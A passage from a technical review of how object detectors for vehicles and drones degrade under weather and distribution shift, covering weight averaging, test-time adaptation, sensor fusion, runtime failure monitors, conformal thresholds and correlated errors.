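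Weight averaging is a cheap countermeasure. The developer keeps a copy of the pretrained network, fine-tunes another, and then averages the two, number by number:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense, because the same position in each does a different job. It can work here because one network grew out of the other. If the change in the weights, $\Delta = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{pretrained}}$, is small enough, the output $f$ is roughly linear along the path between them:

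$$f(\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \alpha\Delta) \approx (1-\alpha)\,f(\theta_{\text{pretrained}}) + \alpha\,f(\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}).$$

The merged network then behaves much like a committee of the two, at the running cost of one.

Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, in *WiSE-OD*, applied this to thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light. Thermal images are scarce, so developers usually start from a detector trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers built two benchmarks by adding 14 simulated corruptions to existing thermal datasets: LLVIP-C, from surveillance images of pedestrians, and FLIR-C, from a camera on a car. They used the strongest corruption level for LLVIP-C and the second of five for FLIR-C, whose images are poorer to begin with. These are the AP scores for Faster R-CNN, at an IoU of 0.5:

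| Version | LLVIP, clean | LLVIP-C, average | LLVIP-C, snow | FLIR-C, average | FLIR-C, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained (α = 0) | 71.2 | 41.0 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 9.8 |
| Merged, α = 0.2 | 93.9 | 75.8 | 67.7 | 46.4 | 14.6 |
| Merged, α = 0.5 | 96.1 | 75.1 | 66.0 | 50.5 | 13.9 |
| Merged, α = 0.8 | 95.4 | 66.2 | 38.5 | 48.3 | 10.4 |
| Fine-tuned (α = 1) | 93.7 | 56.4 | 13.5 | 44.8 | 7.9 |
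| Only output layers trained | 91.8 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 47.1 | 16.9 |

An equal mixture outperformed both of the models it was merged from, on clean and corrupted images. In simulated snow, fine-tuning on thermal images had made the detector worse, but the merged model did better than the detector had before fine-tuning. Freezing the network and training only its output layers did slightly better than merging in snow, but not on average.

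These corruptions come from tests for ordinary photographs, and real snow looks different in a thermal image. Medeiros and colleagues therefore also trained four detectors on real daytime thermal images and tested them on real fog, rain, night and indoor scenes. For YOLOv8n, merging raised AP (averaged over several IoU levels) from 41.8 to 48.1. The other three gained only 1 to 2 points, and all three got worse at night, one by 6.3 points.

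The likely reason is that their pretrained versions scored only 7 to 8 at night, compared with 32 for YOLOv8n's, so merging mixed in a model that could barely do the task. A developer should therefore check before merging that the pretrained detector works at least somewhat in the condition of interest. The choice of $\alpha$ also matters. Under simulated low contrast on LLVIP-C, the fine-tuned detector scored zero, the equal mixture scored 10.6, and the mixture with $\alpha = 0.2$ scored 50.6.

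### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation lets a detector adjust itself to unlabelled images while it works. Most methods build on Tent, from 2021, according to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey. Tent relies on the observation that networks tend to be less sure of themselves in unfamiliar conditions. If $p_c$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$, its uncertainty is the entropy

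$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

For each new batch of images, Tent changes some of the network's numbers $\theta$ by a small step that lowers the entropy:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta H,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Tent restricts $\theta$ to the scale and offset values in the normalisation layers.

Nothing in this update refers to the right answer. If $z_c$ is the raw score for class $c$ before the network turns scores into probabilities, then

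$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_c} = -p_c\,(\log p_c + H),$$

so a step raises every score for which $p_c > e^{-H}$ and lowers the rest. With two classes, the leader gains. A network that is 60% sure a pedestrian is a signpost becomes surer of it. Many detectors give each class its own yes-or-no score, and there the update pushes scores above 0.5 up and scores below 0.5 down. A pedestrian whose score has sunk from 0.88 to 0.34 in fog would sink further, unless changes driven by other objects happened to lift it.

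The entropy is lowest, at zero, when the network gives the same answer to every image with complete certainty. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes this collapse and a milder shortcut in which the network scales up its raw scores. Scores of 1 and 0 give probabilities of 73% and 27%. Multiplying the scores by five changes the probabilities to 99.3% and 0.7% without improving the answer.

Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, ran a classifier through 15 simulated corruptions in a row. One version trained itself on its own most likely answers, which also lowers entropy. Its error rate on the first nine corruptions was 40–54%, lower each time than that of the unadapted classifier. On the tenth, fog, its error rate jumped to 94%, and it stayed above 98% on the last five, including a change of brightness on which the unadapted classifier's error rate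 was only 26%. An operator watching its results would have had good reason to trust it until just before it failed. Tent's smaller steps avoided collapse in this comparison and cut the average error rate from 55.8% to 51.0%, but the researchers also show a run in which Tent collapsed at the third corruption.

Results for detectors are more encouraging, though scores start low. *CD-Buffer* (Song, Kim and Hwang, 2026) trained Faster R-CNN on clear German street scenes and then let it adapt to real images of bad weather. In snow, the detector scored an AP of 11.0 without adaptation and between 10.6 and 17.2 with five adaptation methods. The method that scored best in snow also lowers entropy, but it changes only small modules added to the original network.

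The researchers also tested each method in ten rounds of simulated fog of varying density. In the lightest fog, the score for ActMAD, which updates the whole network, fell from 64.7 in the first round to 46.7 in the tenth, below the 50.5 scored by the detector that never adapted.

A common safeguard is to reset the network to its original state at intervals. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each reset, and that no single interval suits every case. Adaptation also makes the system harder to vouch for, because a car's detector that has adapted to an hour of fog is different from the one that passed the tests.

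### Adding sensors

If no signal from an object reaches the camera, another sensor may still detect the object. Lidar and radar both send out their own signals and time the echoes to measure distance. Lidar, which many self-driving cars use, does this with a laser. Radar also measures speed directly, from the shift in the echo's frequency.

| Sensor | Fog | Glare | Rain | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
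| Camera | Contrast fades with distance | Detail vanishes in bright areas | Drops on the lens and wet reflections confuse the image | Needs headlights or street lamps |
| Lidar | Light fades on the way out and back | Mostly unaffected | Weaker echoes, some from the drops | Unaffected |
| Radar | Nearly unaffected | Unaffected | Slightly weaker | Unaffected |
| Thermal camera | Better than a camera in thin fog, little better in dense fog | Mostly unaffected by headlights | Wet surfaces approach the same temperature | Needs no light |

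Radar holds up best in all four conditions, but it resolves little detail. The smallest angle it can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. For a 4 mm wave and a 10 cm antenna, that is 0.04 radians, or 4 m at a distance of 100 m, so a pedestrian beside a parked van may merge with the van. Newer radars with many antennas resolve about 1°, which is still nearly 2 m at that distance. A camera with 2,000 pixels across a 60° view resolves about 5 cm there.

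Detectors that use thermal cameras can also do worse when conditions change. In Medeiros and colleagues' real-world test, Faster R-CNN, fine-tuned on daytime thermal images, scored 93 in fog and 28 in rain at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The scenes also differed, so rain may not explain the whole gap.

Combining the sensors' data is called fusion. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software merges the detectors' lists of objects. In early fusion, a single network receives the data from all the sensors and learns how much weight to give each one. Late fusion is easier to test piece by piece, but early fusion can detect objects too faint for any one sensor to pick up.

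Both must deal with conflict. Suppose radar reports something ahead and the camera's detector reports nothing. Say the odds of a pedestrian there were 1 to 4 beforehand, and radar is eight times as likely to report an object when a pedestrian is present as when not. If the camera misses 10% of pedestrians in clear air and raises no false alarms, its silence multiplies the odds by 0.1:

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 8 \times 0.1 = 0.2,$$

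which is a probability of about 17%. In fog, where the same camera misses 60%, the odds are 1.2 and the probability is about 55%. The right response to identical readings depends on the weather, so software with fixed weights for each sensor will be wrong in one condition or the other.

This calculation also assumes that the sensors err independently. Dense fog blinds cameras and lidar together, so adding lidar to a camera helps less in fog than their separate miss rates suggest.

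With early fusion, the same problem is harder to see because it is inside the network. If the camera was the best guide in all the training images, the network learns to rely on it and may fail when the camera is blinded, even if the radar still works. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, all nine training methods lost a good deal of accuracy when an input was corrupted or missing. Adding a third input didn't reliably help even when all the inputs worked. With plain training, adding motion data to video and sound lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 67.9% on one dataset and raised it from 59.8% to 63.0% on another. None of these tests involved radar or lidar, but car developers can guard against the same failure by switching off one sensor at random during training.

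Some developers have concluded that cameras alone are better. Tesla, for example, began removing radar from its cars in 2021. The technical case for this has some merit. Road signs, lights and markings are designed to be seen, and people drive without radar. Low-resolution radar produces false alarms from bridges and metal covers in the road, and software that responds to them brakes unnecessarily. If the software learns to ignore radar whenever it conflicts with the camera, the radar adds little. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on every car, which yields more varied training data.

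The reply is that a second sensor is most valuable when it disagrees with the first. Removing radar eliminates the conflict, but the camera still misses what it missed before, and more training data can't recover light that never reached the lens. The comparison with human drivers supports relying on cameras alone only in conditions where people see well, and people crash more in fog and darkness.

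A camera-only car can still be safe if it drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. With one second to react and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 92 m to stop from 100 km/h. If its detector finds pedestrians only within 40 m, it must stay below about 60 km/h. The case for relying on cameras alone is therefore stronger for a car that reliably notices how far it can see and slows down or stops accordingly than for one that has to keep up its speed in fog.

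### A detector that fails only in snow

A delivery van's detector might find 90% of pedestrians in clear weather, in rain and at night, but only 55% in snow. Its developer should first sort the missed pedestrians by where the snow was. Snow on the lens calls for a heater or a wiper, not more training. Falling snow hides parts of people. Snow on the ground changes the background but leaves the air clear, so the image still shows pedestrians clearly.

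Suppose most misses happened with snow on the ground. Collecting images is then fairly easy, because snow can lie for days after a storm. The developer wants images of perhaps 1,000 pedestrians for training and 300 for testing. With 300, a measured recall of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish it from 0.55. If pedestrians appeared as often as they do in XWOD's snow images, it would take about 4,500 images to get 1,300 of them. At busy crossings, where cameras might catch two people per image, it would take 650. The cameras should cover several crossings, and the test images should come from different crossings and days than the training images.

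The developer next fine-tunes the current detector on a mix of the snow images and the old ones, then merges the result with the current detector. Because the current detector is weak in snow, an equal mixture may lose some of the improvement. The developer can try $\alpha$ at 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and, among the versions that do no worse than the current detector in clear weather, in rain or at night, keep the one with the best recall in snow. This comparison needs its own validation images, so that the 300 test pedestrians are used only in the final test. If the new images contain too few cyclists, the developer can try pasting some in from summer photographs, provided the final test uses real cyclists in real snow.

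Domain generalisation is of little use here, because labelled snow images are available. Adaptation during use is also a poor choice, because it added at most 6 points in snow in Song and colleagues' tests and would leave the van running a detector that nobody had tested.

If recall is still too low after retraining, the developer should look at the remaining misses. If people can't find the pedestrian in the image either, more training is unlikely to help much. A thermal camera is a good option for those cases because a warm person stands out against snow. Radar is another. Lidar is less suitable because falling snowflakes return echoes. The van should stay parked when it snows until one of these sensors brings recall in snow up to the required level at the threshold the van actually uses.

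## Noticing during operation that conditions have changed

A delivery van that must not drive in snow needs a way to recognise it. A weather report can warn of snow before a trip, but patchy fog, a smeared lens or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle can turn up halfway through one. A runtime monitor is a component that watches a perception system in use and warns the rest of the machine when the output is unreliable. A separate monitor may still be needed even though low confidence scores from the detector itself could serve as a warning.

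### Why confidence scores are not enough

A low score is a useful warning only if scores match reality. A detector is calibrated when, of all the detections that score about 0.8, about 80% are right. The usual measure of how far it departs from this, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ detections into bins by score and averages the gap between accuracy and mean score:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

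where $B_m$ is the set of detections in bin $m$. If 60 detections score 0.9 and 48 of them are right, while 40 score 0.5 and 20 of them are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the classic study of calibration under shift, tested classifiers under 80 image distortions and found that calibration worsened as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling, a standard repair, divides a network's raw scores by one number chosen on ordinary images. It worked well on other ordinary images, but calibration error rose significantly under strong distortion. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

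Newer results for detectors are mixed. Mahin and colleagues measured the calibration error of their five detectors trained on clear days. The error rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain for Faster R-CNN, and from 0.44 to 0.58 at night for DETR. The three YOLO detectors stayed below 0.03 in every condition. YOLO11m's calibration error fell from 0.021 to 0.014 at night, while its AP fell by more than half.

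A detector can be well calibrated and still miss most objects, because calibration covers only the boxes it reports. Suppose 100 pedestrians are out in fog and the detector reports 40 boxes, each with a score of 0.8, of which 32 are correct. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the detector has missed 68 people. Any monitor that examines only the detections has the same limitation, because an unreported object has no score. Lowering the score threshold recovers some of these objects but not all. Taylor and colleagues kept every box that scored at least 0.001, and 11–18% of the objects still had no matching box.

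When calibration fails, a detector can be overconfident or underconfident. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors under shift, describes both problems and notes that recalibrating without labels from the new conditions is difficult. Taylor and colleagues found underconfidence in a model they trained to estimate the probability that each box was real. The model was almost perfectly calibrated on American driving images, but in fog photographs from another collection, boxes it gave a 9% chance of being real were real 17% of the time. A system that used those estimates would discard more real objects than its designers intended.

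Scores also do badly at the simpler task of detecting unusual images. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026), warnings based on a network's own predictions had an average AUROC of at most 0.543 on shifted images, although the shifts had clearly damaged the network's performance.

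### What a monitor can measure instead

Sensor-health checks run before the detector and look for problems such as a frozen picture, dead pixels, a blocked lens or an exposure far outside the usual range. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, tested such a check in a toy driving simulator. They added a constant to the brightness of every pixel and measured how far the image's histogram, the count of pixels at each brightness, had moved from the original. A steering network still worked with 40 levels added out of 255, was at its limit with 80 and could no longer steer with 120. They propose that a system halt or hand over to a person once the distance passes such a limit.

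These checks need little computation and are easy to understand, but they miss changes in content. A histogram barely changes if a pedestrian blends into a wall of similar brightness. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a detector trained on images of people in summer clothes and then used on people in winter coats. The camera is working properly, so neither noise removal nor a spare camera would help.

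A monitor can instead look inside the network. Each image produces a list of features $z$, and the developer records the average $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of these lists over the training images. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image is then

$$D = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. Another version stores the features of many training images and measures the distance from the new image's features to, say, the fifth nearest stored set.

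But distance from the training data is often a poor guide to error. Ferreira and colleagues point out that familiar images can be dangerous even when some unfamiliar ones are safe. For example, detectors often miss a half-hidden pedestrian on an ordinary street but may have no difficulty with a bus in a new colour. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, used the nearest-neighbour distance to pick out images in which YOLOv8 had missed a person. The method's AUROC was 0.54 on ordinary photographs and averaged 0.69 across the six groups of unusual images in COCO-O.

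Disagreement between models is a third possible signal. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, trained four lidar detectors that differed only in their random seeds. For each car, they measured disagreement as one minus the average overlap (IoU) between the four boxes. This measure separated wrong detections from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.92 at short range and 0.85 at long range on one dataset, but only 0.73 and 0.66 on another. It can't reveal a car that all four networks miss, because there are no boxes to compare, and networks trained on the same data will often miss the same cars. A radar detection where the camera's detector finds nothing is better evidence of a miss, because the two sensors have different weaknesses.

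Checking detections for consistency over time can also reveal a miss. A pedestrian who was in the middle of the road a tenth of a second ago can't have left it, so if the box disappears, the detector has probably failed. Tracking software uses this to keep track of an object through short gaps in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker drops the car after nine missed detections in a row and five more misses lead to a crash. At 10 frames a second, those five misses last half a second, so a useful warning has to come during the first nine. This check can't help with a car that the detector has never reported, because the tracker has no earlier detections to compare against.

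### How often the warnings are right

Because these signals are weak on their own, recent monitors learn from examples of the detector's failures. The developer runs the detector on labelled images, marks each image in which it missed something, and trains a second, smaller network to predict those marks from the detector's internal features. The monitor can react to a missed object because the features may show signs of an object, or of a difficult scene, even when the detector outputs no box.

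*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for a lidar detector. The monitor summarises the features of four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. It was meant to flag any frame in which the detector missed a road user within a strip reaching 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. The detector did so in 918 of 6,019 test frames. The table shows the monitor's performance at different alarm settings. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

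| Frames with a miss that it failed to flag | Good frames that it flagged needlessly | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 20% | 50% | 22% |
| 10% | 64% | 20% |
| 5% | 76% | 18% |

Random alarms would be right 15% of the time, so an alarm at the most sensitive setting carries almost no information. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC only from 0.69 to 0.70. The detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and so are more likely to contain a high-scoring one.

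Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, report that their monitor for camera detectors failed to flag between 3% and 21% of the frames in which the detector missed an object, depending on the detector and dataset. These rates mean little without the monitor's false-alarm rates. The 3% was for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, where the monitor's AUROC was 0.72. Unless the trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms had an unusual shape, those two numbers imply that the monitor also flagged more than half of the frames in which the detector missed nothing.

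Zimmermann and colleagues did better on ordinary photographs. Their monitor compares YOLOv8's features with those of DINO, a general vision network that learned from unlabelled images. It converts each set into a list of 64 numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computes

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Training pushes $s$ up for images in which YOLOv8 found everyone and down for the rest. With an alarm setting that needlessly rejects 5% of good images, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. (Some of the gain probably came from rejecting crowded pictures, in which at least one miss is likely.) At the same setting, the improvement in bad weather was only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor therefore helped much less in the kind of conditions for which a car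 would most need it, and it requires running a second large network on every image it checks.

### Limits on recognising the unfamiliar

Better engineering will improve these figures, but theory sets some limits. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between familiar and new images, which is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two conditions give to any one set of images. The images that trigger a monitor's alarm form such a set, so

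$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{alarm}) \;\le\; P_{\text{familiar}}(\text{alarm}) + d.$$

If images taken in light mist differ from the training images by $d = 0.3$, a monitor that raises an alarm on 5% of familiar images can flag at most 35% of the misty ones. This limit applies to any monitor that judges one image at a time, however much training data it has.

Even when the two conditions don't overlap, the developer must place the boundary using examples from only one side. Any monitor that accepts some images outside the training data will fail completely on a condition that produces only those images. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several theorems of this general kind, showing that learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs is impossible in certain settings. They add that some of the theorems' assumptions may not hold in practice.

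Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the earlier results are too pessimistic, because detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish a strict standard of learning, in which the same number of examples must be enough for every case, from a weaker one, in which the number can depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker standard. This helps researchers more than it helps someone who must approve a system, because nobody knows beforehand which case the next unfamiliar condition will be, or whether the developer had enough examples for it.

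### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Another approach, for conditions with labelled images, is to limit misses in advance. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate at or below a limit $\alpha$. The method works with any detector and doesn't require calibrated scores.

Let $\lambda$ be a setting that makes the detector more permissive as it rises: the detector keeps every box that scores at least $1-\lambda$. (It isn't the price of a miss, for which an earlier section used the same letter.) On each of $n$ labelled calibration images, the engineer measures the share of objects that the detector misses at each setting. The average over the images is $\hat{R}(\lambda)$, and $B$ is the worst possible value for one image, here 1. The rule is to take the smallest $\lambda$ for which

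$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

With 99 images and a budget of 10%, this becomes $0.99\,\hat{R} + 0.01 \le 0.10$, so the measured miss rate must be at most about 0.091. With nine images the rate would have to be zero, and with fewer than nine no setting can satisfy the condition.

To see why the rule works, suppose the engineer also knew the next image's miss rate and chose the smallest $\lambda$ that kept the average miss rate over all $n+1$ images within $\alpha$. If the next image is of the same kind as the others, it is equally likely to be any one of the $n+1$, so its expected miss rate equals that average. The engineer doesn't know the next image's miss rate, so the rule uses the worst possible value, $B$. This can only raise $\lambda$, and a higher, more permissive $\lambda$ never misses more objects.

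The proof also requires that the detector can meet the budget at its most permissive setting. Taylor and colleagues' detector never found 11–18% of the objects, so no threshold could have met a 10% budget. The rule also does not limit false alarms. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extended the rule to detectors by setting the confidence threshold first, then using the same idea for box positions and class labels.

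### One threshold for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues applied the threshold step of that method separately to fog, rain, snow and sand in DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs. They set a limit of 20% on the share of objects missed in an average image. When each kind of weather had its own threshold, the detector missed 18.8–19.4% of objects in an average test image and raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all four, it missed 25.1% in fog. When they repeated the experiment with 200 random divisions of the images, the single threshold exceeded the limit in fog 98% of the time.

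The guarantee on misses also held for the night images from BDD100K, even though the detector is of little use on them. The problem is visible only in the false-alarm count, which was at least 43 per image.

Separate thresholds also require the car to know the weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not identify fog. Separate thresholds make sense only for someone who needs a fixed limit on misses. If the aim is instead to minimize the weighted total of misses and false alarms, with each miss counted as a set number of false alarms, Taylor and colleagues found that separate thresholds did no better than a single one, with totals 0.98 to 1.03 times as high.

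### When the guarantee lapses

The proof depends on the next image being the same kind as the calibration images, and a change in weather breaks that condition. Suppose 90 of the 99 calibration images are clear and nine are foggy, and that at some setting the detector misses 5% of objects in the clear images and 50% in the foggy ones. The average is (4.5 + 4.5)/99 = 0.091, which satisfies the rule. But the guarantee covers only the average over this mix of images, and during an hour of fog the detector will still miss half the objects.

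A lemma in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) implies that the expected miss rate in the new conditions is at most $\alpha + Bd$, where the total variation distance $d$ now compares images together with their labels. With $\alpha = 0.10$, $B = 1$ and $d = 0.3$, the detector could miss up to 40% of objects on average. If clear and foggy images never resemble each other, $d = 1$ and the bound doesn't rule out the detector missing every object.

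The same distance limits how well a monitor can recognise a change, so each method partly makes up for the other's weakness. A change that could ruin the guarantee is, in principle, noticeable, and one too subtle to notice in the images can't do the guarantee much harm. The exception is when the right labels have changed while the images look the same. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* gives less weight to calibration images that are unlike the current ones. As Taylor and colleagues note, nobody knows $d$ in practice, so the weights are guesswork.

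Patel and Jung chose a threshold in clear weather and tested it in rain. They limited wrong detections rather than misses, requiring that, on average over frames, at most 10% of the boxes the threshold let through be wrong. The result was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. The threshold applied to a different signal, one minus the average confidence of the four networks, which separated right from wrong detections about as well in rain (AUROC 0.86) as in clear weather (0.84). The limit failed mainly because wrong detections were more common in rain, which AUROC doesn't reflect.

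They also worked out how much data a guarantee needs. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%, an engineer needs at least 299 independent recordings without a single error, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. Checking the chosen threshold on fresh data, at the stricter confidence level they use for this, takes another 368. Frames half a second apart show the same cars, so only separate drives count as independent recordings. The part of the nuScenes dataset they used has 150 drives, 24 of them in daytime rain. That is too few to show whether any threshold met the 1% limit after conditions changed, and the rise to 17% in rain is suggestive rather than proven.

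### Slowing down, stopping, handing over or aborting

A warning is useful only if the machine has time to act on it. The table compares the options for a car at 100 km/h, assuming gentle braking at 2 m/s², hard braking at 6 m/s², and 10 seconds for a person who has been looking elsewhere to take control safely.

| Response | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 60 km/h, gently | 5.6 s | 123 m |
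| Stop, gently | 13.9 s | 193 m |
| Stop, braking hard | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| Hand over to a person | 10 s | 278 m |
| Abort an action not yet begun | Under 1 s | Almost none |

Any delay in the monitor adds to the distance the car travels. If the monitor waits for 1.5 seconds of bad frames before it warns, the car covers another 42 m.

Handing over to the driver takes the most distance, and until the driver takes control, the car must rely on perception that has just become doubtful. A handover suits slow changes, such as fog that thickens over several minutes. Tesla's warnings about degraded visibility rely on a driver who is already watching the road. A handover can't help with a pedestrian 60 m ahead whom the detector has missed. At this speed, stopping takes 64 m even with hard braking, so the car has to slow down beforehand.

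A car can stop without a person's help, but a stationary car in a foggy motorway lane is a hazard, and the car must perceive the next lane to reach the hard shoulder. Aborting is the quickest response wherever doing nothing is safe. A van can wait in a side street instead of pulling out, and a weapon that needs a person to confirm each target can hold fire. Aborting is no longer an option once the van is in the junction or the munition is seconds from impact.

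The car's response also has to match the reliability of the warnings. At two frames a second, Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor would raise a needless alarm about every 2.5 seconds on average, even at its least sensitive setting in the table above. A car that braked hard each time would be undrivable and would endanger the traffic behind it. Slowing by 10 km/h when alarms persist does little harm if they are wrong, and it shortens the car's stopping distance. The car should brake hard only on stronger evidence, such as a radar echo from something in its path.

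## Turning detection errors into a probability of harm

The risk of injury depends on a detector's recall and false-alarm rate, but also on how common real targets are, whether misses are isolated or consecutive, what the machine does with each detection, and how fast it is moving.

### How common the targets are

Suppose a drone examines every vehicle on a road and flags those it classifies as military. Let $\pi$ be the share of vehicles that really are military, $r$ the detector's recall, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, which here means the share of civilian vehicles that it flags. Of all the vehicles, a share $r\pi$ are military and flagged, and a share $f(1-\pi)$ are civilian and flagged. Precision is therefore

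$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

With the illustrative values $r = 0.90$, $f = 0.02$ and $\pi = 0.05$, this gives

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.05}{0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.045}{0.064} \approx 0.70.$$

Now the drone moves to a dusty region with fewer military vehicles. Let recall fall to 0.60, the false-alarm rate rise to 0.06 and the share of military vehicles fall to 0.01 (also illustrative figures):

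$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.01}{0.60 \times 0.01 + 0.06 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.006}{0.0654} \approx 0.09.$$

After the move, the share of flagged vehicles that are military falls from about 70% to about 9%. An operator who watched only the number of vehicles flagged would not notice, because that number hardly changes. Out of 10,000 vehicles, the drone flagged 640 before the move (450 military and 190 civilian) and flags 654 after it (60 military and 594 civilian).

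Writing precision as odds separates the two causes:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{r}{f} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first factor, which describes the detector, fell from 45 to 10, and the second, which describes the place, fell from 1/19 to 1/99. Either change alone would have cut precision to about one third. A test before deployment can measure $r$ and $f$ in dust, but someone has to estimate $\pi$ for the place where the drone will fly.

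### Misses that come together

A moving camera records the same pedestrian in many frames, so one missed frame rarely matters. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 30% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$, or about 1 in 400. But if the cause is fog that hides 30% of pedestrians completely, a detector that misses someone in the first frame will also miss that person in the next four, and the chance of five misses in a row stays near 0.3.

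Many real cases lie in between. Say a quarter of pedestrians wear coats that blend into the background, and the detector misses them in 90% of frames and everyone else in 10%. The average miss rate is still 0.30, but the chance of five misses in a row is

$$0.25 \times 0.9^5 + 0.75 \times 0.1^5 \approx 0.15,$$

sixty times the figure for independent misses. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) recommends treating errors as a time series for this reason, since causes such as sun glare and shadows last longer than a frame.

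Safety requirements can cover runs of frames as well as single ones. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out the safety argument for SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator, in clear daytime weather only. Its detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. In 99% of five-frame sequences, it may also miss a pedestrian within 80 m in no more than one frame. The second requirement is stricter. With independent misses at a rate of 7%, the share of sequences with two or more misses would be

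$$1 - 0.93^5 - 5 \times 0.07 \times 0.93^4 \approx 0.04,$$

four times the permitted 1%. The miss rate would have to be about 3%. If the detector always missed the same people, they could make up no more than 1% of pedestrians.

Running a model again on the same image also helps less than it would if the errors in each run were independent. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, where to click on a screen. A second call to the same model repeated 64% to 83% of the first call's errors. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models to follow coloured paths through a picture. When two runs of a model failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong answer 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

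A second detector helps only to the extent that it makes different errors. Let each detector miss a share $p$ of objects, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. From the definition of correlation,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

When $p$ is small, the second term soon dominates. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), a paper from Intel, argues that two independent sensing systems would have to fail at exactly the same time to cause a sensing failure. If each failed once in 100,000 hours, both would fail together once in 10 billion hours. With a correlation of 0.01, they would do so about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often.

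*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured this correlation for small image classifiers. It was about 0.7 for two networks trained on the same images and about 0.6 for two trained on separate images. Changing the design of one network made almost no difference. When five networks were each given an image of a handwritten digit from a different angle, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. A camera and a radar differ more than two views of a digit do, so their correlation may be lower, but it would have to be far lower for the second term to be negligible.

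Detectors of different designs also tend to struggle with the same images. *HiBug2* (2025) sorted images into groups by content and identified, for each of four detectors, the 10% of groups where it placed boxes least accurately. These worst groups overlapped by 86% on average, probably because some scenes are hard for any detector. A buyer can check a particular pair of detectors by counting the objects that both miss, as *Differences in Detection* does. If each detector misses 100 of 1,000 objects and 60 of those are the same, the correlation between their misses is $\rho = (0.06 - 0.01)/0.09 \approx 0.56$.

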